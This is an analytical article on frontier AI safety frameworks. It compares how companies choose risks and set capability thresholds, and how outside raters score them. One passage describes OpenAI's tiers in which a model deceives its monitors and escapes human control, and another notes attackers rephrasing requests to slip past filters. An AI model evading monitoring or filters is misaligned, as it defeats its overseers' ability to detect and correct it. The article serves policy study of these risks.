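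NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks include some harms that most others leave out, such as discrimination. This fits Cohere's business, since a bank that buys a model to help process loan applications has more reason to worry about biased decisions than about nerve agents. The difference in scope makes the frameworks hard to compare, because a company can omit biological weapons and still cover the risks its customers are most likely to face.

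Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are missing from METR's count: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai and urged Mistral to publish one. It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that had not signed.

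A company without a published framework may still have an unpublished one. Mistral signed the EU Code, so European regulators may know a good deal about its procedures that its users can't find out.

### One document for the company and one for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, unrelated to Microsoft's framework of the same name, on 28 May 2026. In both cases the older framework remains the company's own policy, and the newer document explains how the company meets its legal duties.

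Anthropic and California's SB 53 define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of the world's basic systems. SB 53's definition starts much lower, with incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Adopting California's definition throughout its policy would require Anthropic to cover many smaller disasters, while using its own definition in its legal document would leave out much of what the law covers. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important and will deal with other legal requirements separately.

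The law may also cover different dangers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI (2026) lists this among the areas its new legal document covers, making that document broader on this point than the company's own policy. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current law.

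Another reason is probably that California can fine a developer for breaking an ambitious promise in its legal framework. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company moved one deadline in a security project from May to September because it wanted to spend the resources on more urgent security work. A public note was enough because the roadmap was voluntary. If the deadline had been in its legal framework, Anthropic might have had to amend the framework and publish its reasons, or defend the delay to the Attorney General.

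The drawback is that a company can put its strongest promises in a document the state can't enforce. Suppose a company promises in its own policy to get an outside review before staff widely use a new model, but promises in the framework required by SB 53 only that staff will assess such use periodically. If it skips the outside review, it breaks its own policy, but the Attorney General would have trouble showing that it broke the framework. The state would have a better case if the company falsely claimed that the review took place, because the law also prohibits misleading statements about risk.

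Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, has made a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Calvin criticises Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker alternative to its main policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A company can fairly defend having a separate legal framework by arguing that lawyers would cut a single document down to promises it was certain to keep, and the public would lose the more ambitious text. But that doesn't justify making the legal framework weak, since it is the one that a state can enforce.

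### SaferAI's study

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve published frameworks. It broke the framework by Campos and colleagues down into 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, quoted the relevant passage, explained its reasoning and suggested an improvement, for a total of 780 scores.

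Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Each score is the share of available marks that the text of a company's framework earned, and doesn't measure how much of the danger the company has removed.

The authors then took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The authors call this score the "peer ceiling", and it varies considerably between the four parts of the study.

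| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |

Governance has the largest gap, and it may also be the easiest to close because banks already have risk officers and internal auditors, so AI developers don't have to invent these roles. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

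Copying competitors would help much less with risk analysis, where the combined best practices score only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that an outsider could check. The study suggests that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing, which would explain why no company does it well.

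Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers and don't describe how staff would notice one that isn't on it. For loss of control, companies typically describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will apply. For major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The paper concludes that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for gradually improving their risk management than to outsiders for holding them to account.

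The scores have several limitations. The study grades what companies wrote, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but describes the tests in one vague sentence will score badly, while one that writes excellent procedures and ignores them will score well. The study acknowledges this, and also notes that it scores whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves judgement.

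SaferAI also helped create the standard, since Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the study and the framework that supplied its criteria. A developer could reasonably object that it never accepted this standard and that some of it is premature. For instance, if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, a precise limit on that probability may give a false impression of control. The objection has less force against the peer ceiling, because every practice that counts towards it already appears in some company's framework, but SaferAI's criteria still determine which practices earn marks. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, so it was grading a text it had worked on.

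The scores are also becoming outdated. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The new version might gain marks for its regular Risk Reports and its rules on outside review, but lose some because Anthropic no longer promises to meet the strictest safeguards regardless of what competitors do. It is unclear from the old score which effect would be larger.

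### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to harm that has already happened. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area. Each panellist decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

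Four of the 37 indicators make up the "safety frameworks" area. The table shows the grades for this area next to the overall grades and scores.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
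| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The index supports several of SaferAI's findings. Anthropic again ranks first, and the panel found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods were unrelated, because the index's four indicators on frameworks have the same names as the four parts of SaferAI's study. Anthropic's B- in the index can't be compared with its 34 percent from SaferAI, because the two scales are unrelated.

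The grades for frameworks don't depend only on published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, one step below xAI's D, without having published a framework. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the D- isn't a grade for either company's own framework.

The overall grades also depend on the institute's priorities. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised, and another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. Both belong to the information-sharing area, so they should not affect the grades for frameworks. Because individual panellists' grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the experts mostly agreed on a C or split between B and D.

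### Why the rankings of Meta and Google DeepMind differ

SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute ranks them the other way round. Much of the difference comes from what the overall grades include. Google DeepMind is ahead in all six areas of the institute's index, but its lead is smallest in safety frameworks, where it has a C and Meta a C-. The gap is much larger for testing (C+ and D+) and information sharing (B- and D+). SaferAI grades only what the framework commits the company to do, not whether the company carries out tests or publishes the results.

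Meta's first framework also fit SaferAI's criteria fairly well, because it described scenarios of harm and stated what the company would do at each level of risk. The institute's panellists could give more weight to other things, such as Google DeepMind's coverage of manipulation and misaligned AI.

The different dates are a less convincing explanation. Meta published its fuller framework after SaferAI's study, and the institute counted the added detail in Meta's favour, which should have helped Meta in the later ranking. Google DeepMind may have improved its text more, but the grades for frameworks are only one step apart. The seven panellists each chose their own weights, so a different panel could easily have put the two companies level or reversed their order.

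## How risks are mapped

Mapping means finding out what could go wrong with a model before anyone designs a test or a safeguard. It consists of three tasks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* groups under risk identification: listing known dangers, searching for unlisted ones, and tracing how each could lead to harm. In the paracetamol case, a developer would list wrong doses as a known danger. By watching how parents use the assistant, its staff might discover that many send photographs of torn labels, which nobody had thought to test. They would then trace how a misread label could lead to a parent giving the wrong dose, and note where someone could still catch the mistake.

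Developers mostly test for the risks they list, so the choice of risk domains matters a great deal. But the name of a domain, such as "cybersecurity", gives testers little guidance on what to test for.

### From a domain to a causal path

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 framework, starts with catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe how a model could substantially contribute to it. Meta then works out which abilities the model would need and designs tests for them. Meta starts with outcomes because they change less than models' abilities do.

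One of Meta's outcomes is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams. In the scenario, criminals automate most of the work of a scam, including choosing victims, inventing personalities, keeping up conversations on several platforms and moving the money. An example is "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim over weeks or months before suggesting a fake investment. The scenario requires AI to make the work significantly cheaper or faster. Meta's two examples of enabling abilities are running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help and passing money through chains of accounts while adapting to anti-money-laundering checks.

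Without the scenario, a team responsible for "cybersecurity" would probably test whether the model can break into computers. Meta tests for its other two cyber outcomes this way, but a model that fails every hacking challenge could still be very good at scamming people. For scams, Meta plans to study the fraud business, find the bottlenecks that limit criminals today and test whether a model could remove them. The scenario also shows where people outside the company could stop the harm, for instance at a bank that notices unusual transfers. Meta doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios because it is still weighing openness against security, so outsiders can't check whether it has missed a step.

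*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends starting with the worst outcomes and looking at past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. It also recommends that developers state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, since a novice and a state-backed group face different obstacles.

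Loss of control has no such precedents, so Meta defines the outcomes in this domain as failures of control, in which the company can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment or can no longer monitor what the model does in operation. Meta reasons that many routes to disaster pass through one of these failures. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Its staff can test for the failures now, but Meta doesn't trace how they would lead to harm and simply assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow.

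A causal path can also make a model look safer than it is. Under its first framework, Meta (2025), the company would investigate whether a model uniquely enabled an attack only if the model had all the enabling abilities for the scenario. Meta argued that if an essential part of the path remained closed, nobody could use the model to reach the outcome. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy objected that a model that helped with only one important step would not meet the threshold. This is a good objection because criminals can get help with the other steps elsewhere. A gang that already has a money launderer, for example, needs a model only for the conversations. Meta's newer version sets the threshold at a "substantial" contribution to a scenario, and its tests for network attacks include whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back.

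### OpenAI's five tests

A developer can write a causal path for almost any danger, so it needs a rule for deciding which dangers to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five tests. If an ability creates a risk that passes all of them, OpenAI makes that ability a "Tracked Category", measures it for every deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards in advance. The table lists the tests and applies them to an invented case, in which a government uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters in another country.

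| Test | What it requires | The case of the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes, since the steps from conversations to votes to a harmful government are easy to describe |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful, since a study can show that people changed their minds but not what a country would then do |
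| Severe | A plausible scenario involves death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Depends on the scenario; a campaign that incited mass violence could qualify, but most election interference would not |
| Net new | The outcome was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that actor with the tools of, for example, 2021 | Probably passes; propaganda is old, but long personal conversations with millions of people would have cost too much |
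| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it | Doubtful, since opinions shift slowly and opponents can respond, though the winner might abolish elections |

OpenAI based its tests partly on the four criteria in Meta's first framework, and added measurability. The two companies also differed on what counts as new. Meta's first version compared an outcome with what people could already do with "existing tools and resources". Read literally, this means a danger would stop being new as soon as any company released a model that made it possible. OpenAI avoids this by giving 2021 as an example of the baseline, and Meta has since specified that the comparison excludes general-purpose AI.

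In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, which don't have to pass all five tests. It explained that the necessary expertise is classified, that builders face physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the subject without access to secret information. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a chatbot adds little, but they also mean that, under the measurability test, a danger can be left off the tracked list partly because the evidence about it is secret.

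### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, writes in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a paper on his site Future of Being Human, that each category had its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

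OpenAI wrote that its framework focuses on a specific definition of severe harm, that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It did not publish a verdict on each criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that the framework covers only specific dangers OpenAI can name and measure. Zvi could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and argued that a company must track risks long before they become problems.

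That may not be the whole explanation. Failing one test would not have kept persuasion out of the research categories, where OpenAI put nuclear weapons. Leaving it out of both groups suggests that OpenAI either doubted persuasion could cause harm on the required scale or thought other parts of the company should handle it. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), supports the second explanation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its specification of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

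Maynard replies that these measures are real but discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of versions. The last point is slightly overstated, since the Model Spec is public and has dated versions. But the Model Spec doesn't commit OpenAI to act if its next model is far more persuasive.

In May 2026 the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal framework. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to regulators in California and the EU. The EU is the more likely cause, because the EU Code names manipulation as one of four mandatory risks, while California's definition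 of catastrophic risk doesn't include it.

OpenAI describes three levels of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for the new entry, manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The EU Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI's published text is a summary of its framework for EU purposes, so the full version may contain more. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also calls its work on manipulation exploratory but does include a threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google recommends only moderately strict security for such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

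OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release. This is plausible for influence operations, since an investigator can see that 500 accounts are pushing the same story, while a tester with one copy of the model sees only a persuasive paragraph. But monitoring can detect a campaign only after it has started, and the company can't monitor a stolen copy of the model. Testing before release would also help the company decide how many investigators it needs.

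Meta's list of domains doesn't include manipulation, but its scam scenario covers a form of it, because the swindler has to win the victim's trust. Meta started from the loss of money, so the scenario doesn't cover persuasion that costs the victim no money, such as a campaign to keep people from voting.

### Cohere's reasons for a different list

Cohere (2025) leaves out most of the dangers that dominate other frameworks. It says the usual approach focuses on catastrophic risks, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy and self-replication, while its own focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its main argument is that studies of how likely models are to develop dangerous abilities and cause harm often lack clear threat models or developed methods. It adds that research on biological risk looks at access to information but neglects the other steps that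 lead to harm, and doesn't systematically compare models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

The criticism of the research has some merit, but it supports doing better studies rather than leaving the danger out. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework for developers of large models. OpenAI also shows that a company can try to meet Cohere's objections. Its lower biological threshold counts help only if it goes beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021, and its tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, including laboratory troubleshooting.

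Cohere's customers are a better reason for its choice. Banks and manufacturers control which employees use an assistant, so a terrorist is less likely to be among them than among the users of a free chatbot. But some customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, where Cohere can't access their data. It can't expect to observe every danger there, so "observable today" is a weak basis for deciding what to look for.

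### Harms to ordinary users

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old talks to an assistant every night for a year. She gradually stops seeing her friends, and when she says that nobody cares about her, the assistant agrees because it tends to agree with its users. The causal path from the conversations to her isolation is clear, but the harm is slow, difficult to measure and far below the severity that OpenAI or Meta requires. If the same thing happened to thousands of teenagers and some of them died, the total harm could in principle reach OpenAI's severity threshold, which doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. The case might still fail the tests for measurability and novelty.

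The table shows the somewhat different reasons why privacy and discrimination are out of scope. Its last column lists the other documents and laws that cover at least part of each harm.

| Harm from an assistant | Why catastrophic-risk frameworks leave it out | What else covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses to distressed or young users | It affects one person at a time | Behaviour specifications; California's law on companion chatbots; the EU Code's examples, which include public mental health |
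| Emotional dependence | It develops slowly and is hard to measure | Companies' own studies; the same California law, in part |
| Loss of privacy | It rarely causes death or enormous economic damage | European data protection law; the EU Code's examples |
| Discrimination | It existed long before AI and affects one decision at a time | Employment and equality law; the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA |

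Meta writes that harms which unfold gradually or can be partly remedied are still serious, and that it addresses them through other safety processes. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, and works to prevent bias in its products. Meta has also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, covering qualities such as honesty and reasonable care, to test whether the models follow it, and to report the results. This could bring some ordinary harms into the same public reports as the catastrophic ones, though Meta does not say that a poor result would stop a release.

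The laws on these harms apply to products and the people who use them, so they can cover companies that SB 53 doesn't. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and adds protections for minors. It can cover a small company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits what any company may do with the personal details that people tell an assistant. Cohere points out that its business customers may have a legal duty not to discriminate in hiring.

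Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high for a tool that summarises job applicants' résumés. It rates a request for sexual material involving children as very severe but unlikely in a business, where employers control how staff use the tools. Cohere adds that the risks would differ if the same models were used in a consumer chatbot. It also counts refusals as a possible harm, for example if a model declines to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones.

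Barrett and colleagues also question the assumption that discrimination is always a small harm. They list "correlated" bias among the factors that can make an impact significant, severe or catastrophic. If a thousand employers each use a different biased recruiter, an applicant rejected by one may succeed with another, but if they all use the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason.

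### Orphan risks and the case for a narrow framework

Maynard calls dangers that drop out of frameworks in this way "orphan risks". He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks tend to stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". His remedy starts by defining risk as a threat to something people value, which could include a teenager's friendships as well as her life.

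Emotional dependence would do badly on all four filters. It has no agreed unit, it rarely causes death, and an auditor would have to read private conversations to check for it. A company that reduced it might also lose users, because people who depend on an assistant come back every day. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the prospect of losing users affects its choices, and the other three reasons alone could lead it to leave dependence out.

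Persuasion returned as a category after the rules changed, which supports Maynard's account. But the differential shows only that the two lists differ, and regulators also leave out harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, excludes nearly all the harms in the table above.

There is also a good case for limiting frameworks to catastrophic harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention proportionate to their size, and Meta made a similar argument in its first framework against spreading effort across many theoretical risks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The strongest measure in a framework is to stop developing or releasing a model, which is sensible if the model could help someone start a pandemic. If the same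 rule applied to every biased summary, a company would either stop constantly or weaken the rule, and the weaker rule might then also apply to models that could help start a pandemic.

This justifies a separate document for ordinary harms, but it doesn't explain why that document should contain no thresholds. A company could measure how often its assistant fails to point a distressed teenager towards help, publish the highest rate it will accept, and promise to withdraw any feature that exceeds it. Many of these harms are easier to study than a pandemic because they are already happening to people researchers can interview.

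### Searching for dangers nobody has listed

A fixed list of risk domains can't reveal a new danger because developers derive their tests from the list. They choose a domain, write scenarios for it and build tests for the abilities in those scenarios. A model could have a dangerous ability that no scenario includes and still pass every test. For example, adding more questions about viruses would make the biological results more reliable but would not reveal that the model had become good at convincing elderly people that it was a relative.

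Meta comes closest to describing a search for new risks. It holds workshops where experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes and scenarios, and it draws on research literature, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Experts in a workshop can discuss only what they imagine a model might do, and Meta admits that "unknown unknowns" will remain. Google says it considers a wide range of risks in its research and continues to assess whether it needs new risk domains. Still, SaferAI scored most companies near zero for committing to identify unknown risks.

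In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a model for a long time without a set target and report anything that surprises them. Ordinary red-teaming gives them a target, such as making the model explain how to produce a banned chemical. Barrett and colleagues recommend this sort of extensive, open-ended interaction to find dangerous abilities, vulnerabilities and other properties that emerge unexpectedly. A team might include nurses, teachers and former fraudsters, give the model tools and memory, and use it daily for several weeks. Such a team would have a fair chance of noticing if the model became more willing to confirm a user's delusions as a conversation grew longer. The developer could then write a scenario for the problem and build a repeatable test.

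The method has limits. Fifty testers can't reproduce what hundreds of millions of users will do, and a six-week test that finds no problems doesn't show that there are none. The method is also hard to write into a framework, because a company can't say in advance what result would count as passing. The company could still commit to a number of hours, a mix of testers and a published account of what they found.

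Meta adds a new risk discovered by testers to its framework only if the risk meets all four criteria for inclusion, so a red team's finding that users were slowly becoming dependent on the assistant would probably go to another part of the company.

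## Acceptable risk and the thresholds that stand for it

A scenario describes how a model could contribute to a disaster. The developer must also decide how much risk of that disaster to accept and how its staff will know when a model exceeds that limit. People often use "threshold" for both the limit and the sign that a model has exceeded it, which can make a framework look more definite than it is. For example, a company can describe in detail the ability that worries it without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

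### Four terms and the rule that joins them

A *risk tolerance* is a limit on harm in the world, such as keeping the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known virus. Staff can't observe either directly, so they need measurable indicators. A *key risk indicator*, usually a score on a test of dangerous ability, shows how high the risk is. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops, shows how well the safeguards work.

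Campos and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the most important kind of threshold on a key risk indicator. It still helps to distinguish the capability from the indicator, because most companies describe the capability in words and then choose tests to stand for it, and a test can be a poor substitute. A model could score well on written questions about viruses and be of little use to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Some key risk indicators also measure things outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models. These can show that a model has become more dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

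If a key risk indicator reaches a set value, then a key control indicator must reach a matching value to keep the risk within the tolerance. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The company must then maintain "security level 3", on a scale of how well it protects the model against different kinds of thieves, to keep the risk within the $500 million limit above. A company that can't reach the required level must pause development until it can.

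The "then" half needs different indicators for different safeguards. For theft, the indicator can be a security level that outsiders have audited. For misuse, it can be the number of conversations a month in which users get around the safeguards. Once a model can cause serious harm by itself, the developer also needs positive evidence that it won't. An indicator for this might be the share of the model's internal components that researchers can accurately explain. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong assurance of this for large language models, so a developer could define the "if" clearly and still be unable to specify the "then".

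### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to carry out a biological attack that kills thousands. A new model, without safeguards, raises the share who are able to attempt it by one percentage point, which makes ten more able attackers a year. Each of them has a 1 percent chance of success. The model therefore adds 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years on average:

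1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1

The company's tolerance is 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. Without safeguards the risk is a hundred times too high, so the safeguards must stop 99 percent of such use:

0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.001

Here the risk tolerance is 0.001, and the capability threshold is the ability level that produces the one-point rise. The key risk indicator might be the model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, with an alarm triggered at the score that experts associate with that rise. The key control indicator is the share of attackers' use that the safeguards stop, which is required to be 99 percent.

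The hardest part is linking the score to the one-point rise. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For cyberattacks, the experts might say which task a model would have to perform to make a criminal group ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. Scores on a test made of such tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmark scores lack.

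Any two of tolerance, ability and safeguards determine the third. If the company's best safeguards stop only 90 percent of such use, the remaining risk is 0.01, ten times the tolerance. The company must either raise its tolerance tenfold or hold back any model that increases the share of able attackers by more than 0.1 percentage points. According to Campos and colleagues, few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice developers mostly have to limit what their models can do.

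The required value also depends on whether the company counts requests or attackers. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past a filter. If attackers each rephrase a request 100 times, about 63 percent of them will get at least one answer. One answer may not be enough to build a weapon, but the calculation depends on the share of attackers the safeguards stop, which can be far lower than the share of requests they stop.

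Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among its models' different abilities. If the 0.001 were split equally between biological and chemical attacks, each would get 0.0005, and the safeguards against biological attacks would have to stop 99.5 percent of them. A company that allows the full 0.001 for every danger accepts several times the total risk it claims to tolerate.

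### What testers can measure in the published thresholds

The published thresholds mostly describe abilities, and none in the table below includes a probability of harm. Their wording matters because testers can measure whether a system meets some parts of a threshold but have to judge the rest.

| Threshold | What testers can measure | What they must judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Whether people with basic technical training do better with the model than with the tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
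| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Whether the model, connected to equipment, can make a regulated or new biological threat with no human help | Whether it could help an expert develop a "highly dangerous" new threat |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Whether the model can carry out a whole attack, or find and exploit flaws, automatically | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" and which flaws matter in practice |
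| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Whether it can exploit previously unknown flaws without human help | How many critical systems count as "many" |
| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Whether a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | What counts as a generation |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons) | Whether people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree get further with the model | What counts as "significantly" helping them |
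| Anthropic, CB-2 (new weapons) | How a well-funded team with the model compares with one that has a leading specialist | Whether the model can replace the specialist for the whole project |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or models can replace all research staff at no more than five times the cost | How fast progress would have been without AI, and what caused the change |
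| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | How far the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour in an experiment | Whether similar changes could reasonably lead to severe harm |

Google DeepMind's critical capability level for manipulation is hard to test because it requires severe harm as well as a change in people's beliefs. An experimenter can measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion of a vaccine, and check again a month later. But the experiment can't show how many people would then refuse the vaccine or how many would die.

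OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI words Tier 2 much like High and Tier 3 much like Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do, or that help experts slightly. The loss-of-control tiers have more original content and depend on how independently a model works and how well it can deceive. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

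That makes Tier 3 hard to test for. If monitors find no deception, the model may be harmless, or it may be too good at deceiving them. Testers would have to rely more on the other part of the description, that the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. OpenAI says these tiers are still exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

OpenAI's legal framework has to cover much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does, because it includes California's cutoff of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Yet the cyber and biological thresholds are worded almost the same in both. A threshold low enough to prevent the larger disasters may be too high to prevent the smaller ones, since a gang might do a billion dollars of damage with a model that can't fully automate an attack on a well-defended company. OpenAI's thresholds may be strict enough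 for both purposes, but showing this requires an argument that starts from each definition of harm.

### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

A model can cross a capability threshold without its developer exceeding any risk tolerance. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the assessment. With filters, access controls and security measures in place, Anthropic still considered the remaining catastrophic risk in that category "very low but not negligible". In the terms of the worked example, the key risk indicator had probably reached its limit, but the company believed its controls were good enough.

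CB-1 also shows that a threshold can change what a company does before anyone measures the risk precisely. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its earlier rules about threats from attackers with modest resources and expertise pushed it to develop more accurate filters for user requests and model answers.

Anthropic has changed CB-2 more. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

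The new wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more exact. The weapon must be capable of causing an event at least comparable to COVID-19. The team has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must let this team complete the whole project, from design to release, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic says it made the change to follow the threat more closely.

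But the threshold is also harder to reach. In another invented example, ten well-funded teams each have a 1 percent chance a year of producing such a weapon. A model that raises each team's chance to 2 percent adds an expected 0.1 events a year, even if every team still needs its specialist. That would be significant help, and for an event on the scale of COVID-19 the added risk would exceed what any regulator is likely to accept. Yet the model would fall below the threshold, because it would not have replaced the specialists. Anthropic may be right that replacing the specialist is the main danger, but it still needs to explain why smaller improvements in a team's chances leave the risk acceptable, because the threshold no longer covers them.

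Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to progress in AI, not researchers' productivity, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

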